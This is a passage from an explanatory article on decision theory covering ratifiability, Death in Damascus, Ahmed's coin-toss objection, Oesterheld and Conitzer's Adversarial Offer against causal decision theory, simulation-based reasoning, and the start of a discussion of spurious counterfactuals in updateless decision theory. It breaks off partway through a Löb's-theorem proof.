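Zollman worries that the driver would abandon this plan on reaching a barn. There is then a 3/7 chance that it is the second barn, so turning is worth 9/7, which is more than the plan was worth at the start (9/8). But at the same odds, keeping to the plan is also worth 9/7. It is worth 9/8 at the first barn and 3/2 at the second, and weighting these by 4/7 and 3/7 gives 9/7, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan.

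### Death in Damascus and ratifiable choices

The linearity argument can also fail when there is a predictor, because the agent's choice may then be evidence about the state of the world. In Death in Damascus, Death has already gone to the city where he expects the agent to be. Let survival have utility 10 and death 0, and let *q* be the agent's probability that Death is in Damascus. Under causal decision theory, staying in Damascus has expected utility 10(1 − *q*) and fleeing to Aleppo has expected utility 10*q*.

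Suppose Death predicts definite choices with 99 per cent accuracy. Once the agent decides to stay, *q* rises to 0.99, so staying is worth 0.1 and fleeing is worth 9.9. If it decides to flee, *q* falls to 0.01, so staying is worth 9.9 and fleeing is worth 0.1. So once the agent has chosen a city, the other one looks better.

Now suppose the agent decides to toss a fair coin, and Death is a predictor of probabilities. Death is then equally likely to be in either city. Staying, fleeing and tossing the coin are all worth 5, so the agent has no reason to change its mind.

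Richard Jeffrey introduced the term "ratifiable" for choices that pass this kind of test. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, explains that problems like Newcomb's had convinced Jeffrey that his evidential theory needed a correction. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, adapts the idea to causal decision theory. The agent supposes that it has made a certain choice and updates its probabilities. The choice is ratifiable if no alternative then has a higher causal expected utility. In Death in Damascus, tossing a fair coin to choose the city is ratifiable, but choosing either city outright is not.

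Flipping the coin is also the ex ante optimal policy in that problem, but a ratifiable policy need not be optimal. In Newcomb's problem, for example, CDT always favours taking both boxes, so the only ratifiable policy is to take both for certain.

Harper proposes that a causal agent should consider only its ratifiable options, and choose the one with the highest causal expected utility. This proposal would give poor advice without mixed strategies, as a game devised by Brian Skyrms shows. An agent takes one of three shells and keeps the money under it. A very good predictor has placed the money as follows:

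| Predicted choice | Under shell 1 | Under shell 2 | Under shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell 1 | 10 cents | nothing | nothing |
| Shell 2 | nothing | $10 | $100 |
| Shell 3 | nothing | $200 | $20 |

An agent that settles on shell 2 will wish it had taken shell 3, and vice versa. Shell 1 is therefore the only ratifiable definite choice, and it pays 10 cents. If the agent can randomize, and the predictor expects each shell with the probability the agent gives it, then taking shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3 is also ratifiable and pays $73.33 on average.

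Harper also uses mixtures to answer an objection by Reed Richter. Suppose the agent's mother lives in Damascus, and seeing her is worth an extra half unit. EDT then recommends staying, since the agent will probably die in either city and might as well see her first. Staying is still unstable under CDT, which Richter counts against CDT. Harper replies that an even mixture guarantees an expected utility of 5.25 on this scale, wherever Death is waiting, while staying for certain is worth about 0.6 on the evidential calculation. This comparison favours the mixture, but EDT would also recommend the mixture if a free coin were available.

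When *q* is one half, the linearity argument applies again, and Harper's coin is worth exactly as much as either city. Gibbard, in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, finds such ties strange in game theory generally. If a mixed strategy is rational, then by expected-utility reasoning so is every move it might select, and so is any other lottery over those moves. Harper's test distinguishes the fair coin from these alternatives only because adopting one of them would change *q*.

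Zollman adds that the agent in Death in Damascus benefits from Death's uncertainty about what it will do, not from its own. It would be just as happy to go to Aleppo for certain if Death did not foresee it. This also explains why the agent can follow the coin after seeing how it lands. If Death made his prediction before the toss, he is still equally likely to be in either city, so the agent gains nothing by switching. The chooser in *Cheating Omega*, by contrast, had a reason to override the coins.

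### When no choice is ratifiable

Mixed strategies do not always provide a ratifiable option. *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts* (Halpern, 2018) proves that one exists if randomizing does not itself reduce utility and if choosing a mixture gives the agent no evidence about the world beyond the weighted average of what its component actions would give. The proof resembles John Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium.

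Halpern shows how a predictor can violate the second condition. An agent chooses between a red box and a blue box, and an accurate predictor has put $1,000 in the one it expects the agent to leave. A fair coin is ratifiable here, as in Death in Damascus. But if the predictor puts the money in the red box whenever it expects the agent to randomize, no option is ratifiable. An agent that has chosen to randomize would prefer to take the red box for certain, one that has settled on the red box would prefer the blue one, and one that has settled on the blue box would prefer the red one.

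There is no ex ante optimal policy either. An agent that takes the red box with probability 0.999 earns $999 on average, and it can get as close to $1,000 as it likes by raising that probability. But once the probability reaches 1, the money moves to the blue box. Here too, the predictor reacts sharply to an exact probability.

A penalty for randomizing violates Halpern's other condition. Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium if using a mixed strategy carries even a tiny penalty. A player who randomizes could instead play a single move that is a best reply, which would do at least as well before the penalty and would avoid it. But if neither player randomizes, at least one of them will want to switch moves.

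Harper calls decisions without a ratifiable option "genuinely pathological" and accepts that causal decision theory makes no recommendation in them. Halpern disagrees about penalizing randomization, which he considers quite natural because randomizing takes mental effort.

### Dicing with Death

The philosopher Arif Ahmed turned such a charge into an objection to CDT in *Dicing with Death* (2014). As Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, retells the story, a merchant in Damascus offers to toss a fair coin for a small fee. If the agent accepts, it goes to Aleppo on heads and stays in Damascus on tails. Death can foresee whether the agent will accept, but not how the coin will land. With a fee of *c*, the payoffs are:

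| | Death in Aleppo, heads | Death in Aleppo, tails | Death in Damascus, heads | Death in Damascus, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy the toss | −*c* | 10 − *c* | 10 − *c* | −*c* |

Under EDT, going to Aleppo and staying are each worth 0.1, because there is a 0.99 probability that Death will be in whichever city the agent chooses. If the agent buys the toss, the coin sends it to the city without Death half the time, so the toss is worth 5 − *c*. EDT therefore recommends buying the toss at any fee below 4.9, nearly half the value of the agent's life.

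CDT uses the same probability *q* that Death is in Damascus in every row. If the agent thinks both cities equally likely, going and staying are each worth 5, and the toss is worth 5 − *c*. The agent refuses to pay for the toss because it appears to offer the same chance of survival as going or staying.

CDT never recommends the toss for any value of *q*, however small the fee. Going to Aleppo is worth 10*q* and staying is worth 10(1 − *q*). These add up to 10, so one of them is always worth at least 5, while the toss is worth 5 minus the fee. This is the linearity argument again, since the toss is a mixture of the two options.

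Harper's rule does not require the agent to pay for the toss either. If the toss is the only way to randomize, none of the three options is ratifiable. Buying the toss fails because an agent that has decided to buy it thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, and so would do better to pick a city and save the fee.

### Deliberating until neither city looks better

Defenders of CDT answer that the calculation stops too early. As the agent begins to favour one city, it gains evidence about where Death is, and it should use this evidence before acting. In *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon names Frank Arntzenius, James Joyce and Brad Armendt as advocates of this approach, which builds on Skyrms's models of deliberation.

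Suppose the agent starts out 50 per cent inclined to stay in Damascus, 30 per cent inclined to go to Aleppo and 20 per cent inclined to buy the toss. If Death predicts definite choices perfectly, and picks a city at random when he expects a toss, he is in Damascus with probability 0.5 + 0.2/2 = 0.6. Going is then worth 6, staying 4 and the toss 5 − *c*. The agent becomes more inclined to go, but this makes Death more likely to be in Aleppo, so going becomes less attractive. Lu shows that this process can settle only when the agent is equally inclined towards the two cities and certain not to buy the toss.

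Something then has to break the tie. Harper writes that the agent "will have reasoned himself into becoming a chance device", and recommends the even mixture. Joyce lets the agent pick either city by any arbitrary method. Philosophers also disagree about how to calculate the value of a mixed result. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that Arntzenius's version often calculates expected utilities incorrectly, and tentatively defends Joyce's.

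Joyce's version gives the agent a consistent reason to refuse the merchant, because at the end of deliberation each city is worth 5 and the toss is worth less. Whether the agent survives half the time depends on whether Death can foresee how the agent will break the tie.

Schwarz (2017), in a post also titled *Dicing with death*, sets out the possibilities. In the table below, Death perfectly predicts whatever he can foresee, and an agent that chooses a city by reasoning alone always dies.

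| What Death can foresee | Agent deliberates to a tie | Agent buys the toss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the tie-break nor the coin | 5 | 5 − *c* |
| The coin only | 5 | −*c* |
| The tie-break only | 0 | 5 − *c* |
| Both | 0 | −*c* |

Schwarz counts the first two rows in favour of CDT. That is fair only if an EDT agent cannot leave its choice to the same kind of tie. If it can, EDT also recommends the tie, which gives an even chance of survival for free.

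Ahmed's objection depends on the third row, where refusing the toss is fatal. Schwarz argues that CDT does not recommend the tie there. In Skyrms's models, an undecided agent compares each option with the value of its present indecision. Here indecision is worth 0, because the agent knows Death will foresee how it will choose. Each city still has a causal expected utility of 5, so the agent should move away from indecision. But deliberation can't settle on either city. It can't settle on the toss either, because an agent certain to buy the toss would prefer to pick a city and save the fee, so no state is stable.

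Schwarz suggests that CDT might then make no recommendation, or might need an extra rule for choosing among unstable states. If the rule is to pick the state with the highest value for an agent already in it, the agent pays the merchant for the toss, which is worth 5 − *c*, while the other options are worth 0. But the rule calculates the value of being certain to take an option using the probabilities that hold if the agent takes it, as EDT does, so the agent pays for EDT's reason. The rule would not make the agent take one box in Newcomb's problem, because taking both is stable there and the rule never applies.

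Schwarz also doubts that buying the toss is obviously rational. Suppose the agent had to give up both arms for it. An agent confident that it will do so can see that going straight to Aleppo offers the same chance of survival without the injury. But if it goes to Aleppo for this reason, Death will have foreseen that and will be waiting there. The decision to buy the toss is therefore unstable, but this reasoning doesn't give the agent a safer plan.

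In a later post, Schwarz is less confident that deliberation solves the problem. Suppose Death is right only 60 per cent of the time, but his sister will kill the agent at once if it ends up unsure what it will do. The agent should surely choose one of the cities and take its 40 per cent chance of survival, although neither choice is ratifiable. Schwarz wants a decision theory to cover such cases, because it should work as instructions for building an ideal agent.

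### Could Death foresee one and not the other?

Lu agrees with Ahmed that CDT never recommends the toss, but denies that this refutes CDT. One reply is that the agent doesn't need to buy randomness, because it could toss the penny it would have paid the merchant. If Death can't foresee that toss either, refusing the merchant is correct, and EDT recommends it too. This reply removes the disagreement between CDT and EDT by adding a free option that Ahmed's problem leaves out.

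Lu also doubts that Death could predict how the agent will break the tie but not how the coin will land. If Death relies on the agent's past behaviour, he has no earlier meetings of this kind to learn from. If he simulates the agent's reasoning, he can follow it as far as the tie, after which the final choice looks random even to the agent.

A choice can look random to the agent and still be predictable to somebody else. The agent might have a habit of taking the first option mentioned without knowing it. A program might break ties with a pseudorandom generator whose seed Death knows. In both cases Death can foresee the tie-break but not the merchant's coin, which is an unpredictable random source, so the third row of the table is coherent. Lu's doubt has more force for human beings, since nobody knows how predictable their arbitrary choices are.

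### Refusing and accepting the consequences

Lu's last defence accepts Death's predictive powers and assumes that the agent has no free coin. It compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99 per cent of shots. The kicker has a device that randomizes the direction of the shot at the last moment but leaves a small scar. In the first version, the goalkeeper watches the kicker's face and muscles until the shot. CDT recommends using the device because it prevents an accurate prediction. In the second, the goalkeeper chooses a side when the kicker steps onto the pitch, and then closes his eyes. Lu argues that the device now has no benefit and still leaves a scar, and that people favour the coin in Ahmed's story because they confuse that story with the version in which the goalkeeper is still watching.

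The comparison correctly shows that the device has no causal effect on a goalkeeper who has already chosen. But if the goalkeeper is as good as Lu stipulates and cannot foresee what the device will do, kickers who use the device will score about half the time, while those who don't will score about once in a hundred shots. Lu accepts that followers of CDT would do badly here and blames the situation, as defenders of two-boxing do in Newcomb's problem. Halpern agrees with Joyce that an agent should take the act CDT recommends and accept any regret that follows.

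That defence is weaker here than in Newcomb's problem. An agent that takes both boxes and gets $1,000 can say that the closed box was already empty, so it never had a chance of getting the million. In Ahmed's story every agent chooses between a safe city and a fatal one, so an agent that refuses the toss and dies could have survived by going to the other city.

The causal estimate that each city is worth 5 also conflicts with what the agent knows. Death will almost certainly be in the same city as an agent whose tie-break he can foresee, so such an agent survives far less than half the time, even though the probability that Death is in Damascus may well be one half. *Death in Damascus*, an online reference article, makes this objection to simple versions of CDT and adds that a bookmaker could exploit the mistaken estimate. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer, a seller uses a similar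 mismatch to take money from a buyer who follows CDT.

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) take Ahmed's case to show that CDT considers too few of the ways the world can depend on a decision. Death's prediction depends on how the agent makes decisions, though not causally on what the agent does tomorrow. Under their alternative, functional decision theory, the agent asks what would follow if its decision procedure gave one answer or another. They acknowledge that a full statement of the theory still needs an account of what would be true if a procedure gave an answer it logically cannot give, and of when two procedures are similar enough to count as making the same decision.

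## Does a coin protect a predictable agent from being exploited?

In Ahmed's story, Death will visit one of the two cities whatever the agent does, so defenders of CDT can blame the situation for the result. Oesterheld and Conitzer designed the Adversarial Offer to block this reply by letting the agent decline and lose nothing.

### The Adversarial Offer

A seller offers two boxes for $1 each. The buyer cares only about his average winnings and may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy, so she filled both if she expected him to buy neither. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75. For now, the buyer has no random device whose result she cannot predict.

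If the buyer buys a box, it contains money only if the seller was wrong. Her average profit is therefore $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25, and he loses the same amount. EDT recommends buying nothing because it uses this calculation.

CDT uses the buyer's beliefs about the boxes before he takes his own choice into account. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be his probabilities that she predicted box 1 or box 2, and *p*₀ his probability that she predicted no purchase. For him, box 1 contains money with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂, and box 2 with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These probabilities add up to 1 + *p*₀, so the larger is at least 1/2. By his estimate, buying that box has an expected profit of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so CDT recommends buying it.

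Once the buyer has paid, he knows which box he chose, so he now agrees with the seller that it is empty with probability 0.75. Even if a hundred losses made him certain of the seller's skill, he would still buy again, because the $0.50 estimate holds whatever he believes about the prediction.

A CDT agent does not lose money this way in Newcomb's problem. An agent that expects to take both boxes and find the closed one empty would pay at most $1,000 to play. The Adversarial Offer, by contrast, gives other people a reason to seek out CDT agents, and it works whichever decision theory the seller accepts.

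### How well must the seller predict?

With $3 in the boxes, the seller makes a profit only if she is right more than two thirds of the time. But a less accurate seller can profit by choosing a smaller prize. Suppose her accuracy is 1/2 + ε and the prize is *x* dollars. CDT recommends buying if *x*/2 is more than the $1 price, so *x* must be above 2. The seller profits if (1/2 − ε)*x* is less than $1, so *x* must be below 2/(1 − 2ε). Some prize meets both conditions whenever ε is positive. A seller who is right 51 per cent of the time could use a prize of $2.02 and earn about a cent per sale on average.

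People are often this predictable even when it puts them at a disadvantage. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61 per cent more often than it lost. A program with that record could pay $6 for each loss, collect $5 for each win, and still earn about 79 cents per decided round. A human opponent who follows CDT would always find a move that looks profitable at these stakes. Whatever the program plays, one of the human's three moves wins $6, one loses $5 and one draws. The payoffs that CDT expects from the three moves therefore add up to $1, so at least one of them is 33 cents or more. The program's opponents presumably played for fun, so they might be harder to predict with money at stake.

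### Paying 20 cents to be left alone

The buyer in the Adversarial Offer loses money only on average, and CDT and EDT disagree about which average is the right one. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a second version in which the loss is certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. She has not tried to predict whether he will pay, and he cannot commit on Monday to refusing the boxes on Tuesday.

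On Monday the buyer treats Tuesday's choice like any other future event. He expects to buy a box and gives it a 0.25 probability of containing money, so going ahead is worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. Paying $0.20 loses less, so CDT recommends it. He could have kept the 20 cents by refusing both offers. Philosophers call such a series of offers a Dutch book, because an agent who follows the theory's recommendation at each step is sure to lose money.

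The problem is the agent's choice on Tuesday, since an agent that follows EDT on Monday also pays if it knows it will follow CDT on Tuesday. The seller would prefer that the buyer refuse to pay on Monday, because a buyer who goes on to Tuesday brings her 25 cents on average.

Defenders of CDT can point out that sensible agents sometimes disagree with their later selves. In Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends paying to commit to one box before the predictor examines the agent, but taking both boxes afterwards, when the agent can no longer influence the prediction. EDT changes its advice in a similar way if both boxes are transparent, because an agent that has seen the contents learns nothing more from its own choice. The buyer's change of mind is harder to excuse because, between Monday and Tuesday, the buyer neither loses influence over the prediction nor sees what the boxes contain.

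### A fair coin earns fifty cents

The buyer can protect himself by tossing a fair coin that the seller cannot predict, then buying box 1 on heads and box 2 on tails. If she expected him to buy a particular box, only the other box contains $3, and he buys it half the time. He earns 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 on average. If she expected no purchase, both boxes contain $3 and he earns $2. On average, the seller now loses money instead of making a profit.

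EDT recommends the toss, since buying a chosen box is worth −$0.25 and buying nothing is worth $0. Orthodox CDT never strictly prefers the toss to the better-looking box, by the linearity argument. Suppose the buyer is sure that only one box is full and thinks it is 60 per cent likely to be box 1. Box 1 then looks worth $0.80, box 2 $0.20 and the toss $0.50. He therefore buys box 1, but a seller who predicted this will have left it empty.

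CDT permits the toss only when both boxes look equally good. Even then, a buyer who breaks ties alphabetically takes box 1 and remains predictable. The seller can also remove the tie by always leaving an extra cent in box 1. A buyer who requires his choice to be ratifiable, which orthodox CDT does not demand, would restore the tie by adjusting the odds of the toss. If the seller predicts each box with the same probability that the buyer chooses it, the buyer should take box 1 about 50.17 per cent of the time.

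A buyer who tosses the coin only occasionally gets less protection. Suppose the seller predicts correctly half the time when he tosses and three quarters of the time when he doesn't. If he tosses on one purchase in three, her overall accuracy falls to two thirds, and she breaks even with a $3 prize. But if she lowers the prize to $2.50, CDT still recommends buying, and she earns about 17 cents per sale.

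### If the seller predicts the toss

Now suppose the seller still cannot foresee how the coin will land, but leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will let it decide his choice. If she detects a planned toss with probability *d* and otherwise fills one box, the toss earns him $0.50 − $1.50*d* on average. When *d* is above one third, he loses money on average by tossing, and EDT recommends walking away.

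CDT's answer is less definite, because the buyer may now think both boxes are empty. Let *r* be his probability that she predicted a toss. The probabilities of money in the two boxes now add up to at least 1 − *r*, instead of at least 1. If *r* is below 1/3, at least one box still looks profitable, so he buys one. If *r* is above 2/3, neither box looks profitable, so he declines. In between, his decision depends on how he divides the remaining probability. A CDT buyer can therefore avoid the loss, but only because he suspects the seller expected him to randomize.

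The buyer's escape from exploitation is unstable. The table shows how much each purchase seems worth to him once he has settled on a plan, if the seller always predicts plans correctly.

| Plan he has settled on | Box 1 looks worth | Box 2 looks worth | He would rather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | $2 | buy box 2 |
| Buy box 2 | $2 | −$1 | buy box 1 |
| Buy nothing | $2 | $2 | buy either box |
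| Toss the coin | −$1 | −$1 | buy nothing |

No plan is ratifiable. Uneven odds don't help, and neither does a random choice between buying and not buying, because the seller empties the boxes for any plan that depends on a randomizing device. Without this penalty, the fair coin would be ratifiable. A defender could object that the buyer can also hide whether he is randomizing. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that one might then as well deny that problems like Newcomb's can arise at all.

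The instability depends on the seller reacting to the mere fact that the buyer randomizes. Suppose instead that she runs two independent simulations of him, fills neither box if they disagree, and otherwise fills the boxes as before. Her response now changes smoothly with his policy, and one policy is ratifiable. Under that policy, he buys each box with probability about 0.24, buys nothing the rest of the time, and breaks even. The ex ante optimal policy is to buy each box about 10 per cent of the time. Both simulations then usually buy nothing, so she usually fills both boxes, and he earns 19 cents on average.

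The seller can also raise the prize to win back a buyer who suspects that the boxes are empty. If he thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that she predicted a toss, a prize of $21 makes at least one box look worth 5 cents more than its price. But each mistake then costs her $21, so she profits only if fewer than one in 21 of the boxes she sells contain money.

### If the seller sees the toss

Suppose instead that the seller fills the boxes as in the original offer, but empties them if she sees the buyer toss a coin. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that she might even detect the brain activity of someone silently reciting a counting rhyme. Since the toss causes this penalty, tossing and buying is worth −$1 under CDT, and no CDT buyer does it. But picking a box outright still looks as good to him as it did in the original offer, so he does that and loses 25 cents on average.

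If the seller notices only one toss in a hundred, the coin still earns the buyer 48.5 cents on average, and EDT recommends using it. CDT now strictly rejects it, because one of the boxes always looks worth 50 cents or more. Even this slight risk of being caught leads a CDT buyer to buy a box at an expected loss instead of tossing the coin.

### Denying that the seller could predict him

The most convincing defence of CDT would be a proof that nobody can set up such an offer. It would have to show that a CDT agent is completely unpredictable, since any accuracy above one half is enough to set one up. Even Neal, who defends CDT, accepts that moderate accuracy needs no new technology. But Neal thinks nobody could stage Newcomb insurance, where the agent also bets on whether the prediction was accurate, without simulating the agent's thoughts.

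Denying that the buyer can be predicted is least plausible when the buyer is a deterministic computer program. A seller with the source code can run the program and see which box it buys. Defenders of CDT would have to say that no such program can follow CDT, which Oesterheld and Conitzer find unsatisfactory. They also reject the reply that CDT was never meant for these cases, because the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which made CDT famous.

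### Choosing a whole policy

A CDT agent could choose one plan for both days and, on Tuesday, follow the plan it would have committed to on Monday. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this policy-CDT. The possible plans are to pay the 20 cents, buy box 1, buy box 2, or refuse everything. Refusing everything costs nothing, so it is better than paying the 20 cents whatever the seller has predicted, and the agent is no longer certain to lose money.

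The seller still makes money. She made her prediction on Sunday, so on Monday one of the plans to buy a box looks better than refusing everything. A policy-CDT buyer refuses to accept a certain loss of 20 cents, then buys a box and loses 25 cents on average. Schwarz points out the weakness of this kind of planning, which is that a plan may maximize causal expected utility only for an agent that believes it won't choose that plan. For example, box 1 looks like a good purchase because the buyer thinks he will probably buy box 2.

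It is also unclear when the planning should start. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, has its brain scanned by a predictor on Friday, and faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If policy-CDT follows the plan that looked best before the first decision, the agent takes one box, because on Thursday a commitment could still have influenced the scan. Without the Thursday decision, the agent takes both boxes. If the buyer's wife makes Monday's decision using their joint account, she faces the same costs as he would, but his policy does not obviously cover her choice. Rothfus (2022), in *A plan-based causal decision theory*, develops a related proposal that removes the mismatch between how CDT usually values present and future acts.

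### Refusing to settle on one probability

The causal estimate of 50 cents assumes that the buyer assigns a single probability to each prediction. He might instead consider several probability distributions and judge each option by its lowest expected value among them. Suppose that one distribution gives box 1 a 25 per cent chance of containing money and box 2 a 75 per cent chance, and another reverses the figures. Each box's lowest expected value is −$0.25, so he buys neither. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so is worth $1,000 more under every distribution. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this one of the more promising ways to modify CDT.

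Such a buyer also has a reason to use a coin. A fair toss between the boxes is worth $0.50 under both distributions, so it has a better worst case than either box and is better than buying nothing. The linearity argument fails here because the two boxes have their worst cases under different distributions, and the toss balances them. If the seller empties the boxes when she sees the toss, its value falls to −$1 and he buys nothing. If she empties them because she predicts a toss, he also buys nothing, provided he takes seriously the possibility that both boxes are empty.

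This works only if his range of distributions is wide enough. He still buys a box if every distribution he considers gives it more than a one in three chance of containing money. But a very wide range makes him turn down good bets when nobody is predicting him. If a stranger hides $3 in one of two boxes that sell for $1 each, and the buyer has no idea which, he may refuse both unless he has a coin.

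Solomon shows that risk aversion can similarly let a CDT agent play safe in unstable problems like this. In the Adversarial Offer, a buyer who thinks each box is equally likely to be the only full one could gain $2 or lose $1. He declines only if losing $1 matters more to him than gaining $2. A seller who predicts accurately enough could raise the prize until the buyer accepts.

### Staying undecided, or giving up CDT

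Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, denies that CDT should recommend buying a box at all. On the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, an option must maximize expected utility at the moment of choice, when the agent knows what it is about to do. Neither buying a box nor buying nothing passes this test, so the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer profits on average and has no reason to pay 20 cents on Monday. Schwarz adds that the buyer then does better than followers of EDT. As in Ahmed's story, that holds only if an EDT buyer cannot randomize similarly.

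If the seller can foresee how the indecision will end, no state is stable. Schwarz suggests that declining is then intuitively better than buying, or else that CDT neither permits nor forbids any option. In the second case, a buyer who expects to make a foolish purchase on Tuesday could reasonably pay the 20 cents as insurance. CDT would not have recommended the two choices that together guarantee a loss. But it may offer no advice to this buyer, who needs it because he is predictable and has no coin.

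Schwarz finds it harder to dismiss a related problem from Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle*. An agent takes box A, B or C and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A predictor has put nothing in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the one after it, and a debt of $100 in the one before it. If the agent holds A and decides to swap, it should expect a debt in A and nothing in B, so swapping looks $40 better. If it decides to keep A, it should expect nothing in A and $100 in B, so swapping still looks $40 better. CDT therefore always recommends the swap. If the predictor is always right, an agent that follows CDT ends up with an empty box and loses $60, while one that follows EDT keeps its first box and breaks even.

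A fair three-way draw would protect the agent here too. If the predictor cannot foresee which box the agent takes, the box it holds and the next one are both worth nothing on average, so the agent has no reason to pay for a swap. Schwarz argues that without such a draw the set-up subtly favours followers of EDT, much as Newcomb's problem does, because the predictor puts a debt in the first box of an agent she expects to swap.

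The remaining option is to give up CDT. Agents who follow EDT, or one of several newer theories that recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, buy nothing in the original offer and so lose nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer regard the offer as a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT, but they don't claim that EDT has no difficulties. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) describes a multi-stage problem in which EDT agents predictably earn less than CDT agents. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that, under the assumptions behind recent charges of inconsistency over time, every decision theory that satisfies two attractive principles faces similar trouble. These results weaken the argument from the 20-cent payment more than the argument from the original offer, which involves only one choice.

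### When the agent may be the simulation

If the predictor works by simulating the agent, CDT may have another way to avoid exploitation, because the agent may itself be the simulation. Neal uses this idea to defend taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask how widely the idea applies in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, where "anthropics" means reasoning about which of several situations one is in.

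One of their examples is a predictor who is 75 per cent accurate. She tosses a coin. On heads she fills the closed box at random, and on tails she simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes only that box. The agent could be the real chooser after heads, the real chooser after tails, or the simulation after tails. One common rule gives each possibility a probability of 1/3. Taking only the closed box then gains $1,000,000 with probability 1/3 and costs $1,000 with probability 2/3, a net advantage of about $332,667. CDT therefore recommends taking only the closed box, which is also the ex ante optimal policy.

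Cooper and colleagues prove that this works in general when the prediction varies smoothly with the agent's policy. The agent can then hold beliefs about its situation that make the ex ante optimal policy ratifiable, even if the predictor doesn't literally simulate the agent. Other policies may also be ratifiable. In their variant of the prisoner's dilemma, three policies are ratifiable, and one of them has the lowest ex ante value of all.

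The method can fail when the predictor reacts to a sharp threshold. In one example, she poisons a bottle of wine if she foresees any chance that the agent will drink it. Good wine is worth 1, no wine 0 and poisoned wine −100, so the best policy is never to drink. But an agent certain to abstain knows the wine is safe, so CDT recommends drinking. Cooper and colleagues show that no reasonable beliefs about being the simulation can prevent this. If the predictor instead ran one independent simulation and poisoned the wine only if the simulation drank, the best policy would be to drink about one time in 200.

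Their results also assume that the agent and its copies randomize independently. They may share the same policy, but each makes its own draw. To show why this matters, Cooper and colleagues change the Adversarial Offer so that the seller runs one simulation of the buyer. If the simulation buys a box, she puts $3 in the other one. If it buys nothing, she puts $3 in one of the boxes at random. The buyer's average payoffs are:

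| Policy | Buyer and simulation draw separately | Both get the same draw |
|---|---|---|
| Always buy box 1 | −$1 | −$1 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 |
| Pick a box by fair coin | $0.50 | −$1 |

With separate draws, the coin is the ex ante optimal policy and the only ratifiable one. If the agent is the real buyer, each box is worth 50 cents. If it is the simulation, its choice affects only which box gets the money, and the real buyer is equally likely to pick either box. The agent therefore has no reason to abandon the coin in either case.

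With a shared draw, the real buyer always picks the box that the simulation picked, and that box is empty. The best policy is to buy nothing, but CDT cannot recommend it. An agent that expects to buy nothing reasons that if it is the simulation, its choice doesn't matter, because the real buyer will buy nothing. If it is the real buyer, each box has an even chance of containing $3, so buying one gains 50 cents on average after the price. Any probability of being the real buyer is therefore enough to make it buy.

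Other beliefs don't help. If the agent thinks its counterpart is more likely to buy box 1, it prefers box 2 in either role. If it is the real buyer, the money is more likely to be in box 2, and if it is the simulation, choosing box 2 puts the money in box 1, where the real buyer is more likely to get it. Cooper and colleagues conclude that when copies cannot randomize independently, there may be no beliefs under which CDT recommends the ex ante optimal policy.

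The fair coin gives less protection when the randomness is partly shared. If the two draws are the same with probability *s* and otherwise independent, the coin earns $0.50 − $1.50*s*, so it is profitable only when *s* is below one third. The value of *s* is 1 if the seller copies a program together with its stored seed, and 0 if she runs the copy with a fresh seed.

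## What is the chicken rule, and to whom does it make an agent unpredictable?

A seller who copies a program together with its seed can predict everything the program will do. A program that can read its own source code has the same information about itself, so it might work out its choice before making it. That would be a problem for an agent that chooses by comparing what would happen if it took each action. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that an agent that is part of its own environment takes only one action, and which one it takes is a fact about that environment. Any question about what would happen if it took a different action therefore has a false premise.

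### Choosing by proof

Much of the work on this difficulty is in updateless decision theory (UDT), a relative of functional decision theory. A UDT agent considers what would follow logically from each output its program might give. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) gives an exact procedure for this. The world is a program, U, that outputs the agent's payoff, and the agent is a smaller program, A, that runs inside it. The agent has the source code of both and a formal system, S, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof. S can be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, because one can encode statements about programs as statements about numbers. For each action *a*, the agent looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if A = *a*, then U = *u*". It then takes the action with the highest *u*.

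In logic, an "if–then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if S proves that the agent will not take some action, S also proves that if the agent takes it, the agent will get nothing, and that if the agent takes it, the agent will get a million. These statements are spurious counterfactuals, which are formally valid but useless for judging what the action is worth.

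The standard example is a choice between $5 and $10, where U pays whatever the agent takes. Suppose the agent's search finds "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" before it finds "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10." The agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5. Since it does not take the $10, the statement that misled it is true. The agent can therefore make this mistake even if its formal system is sound, meaning that everything the system proves is true.

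It may seem that S could not prove anything about the choice before the agent has made it. Löb's theorem shows how it could. The theorem says that if S proves "if P is provable in S, then P is true", then S proves P. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, applies it with "the agent takes the $5" as P:

1. Suppose S proves that the agent takes the $5.
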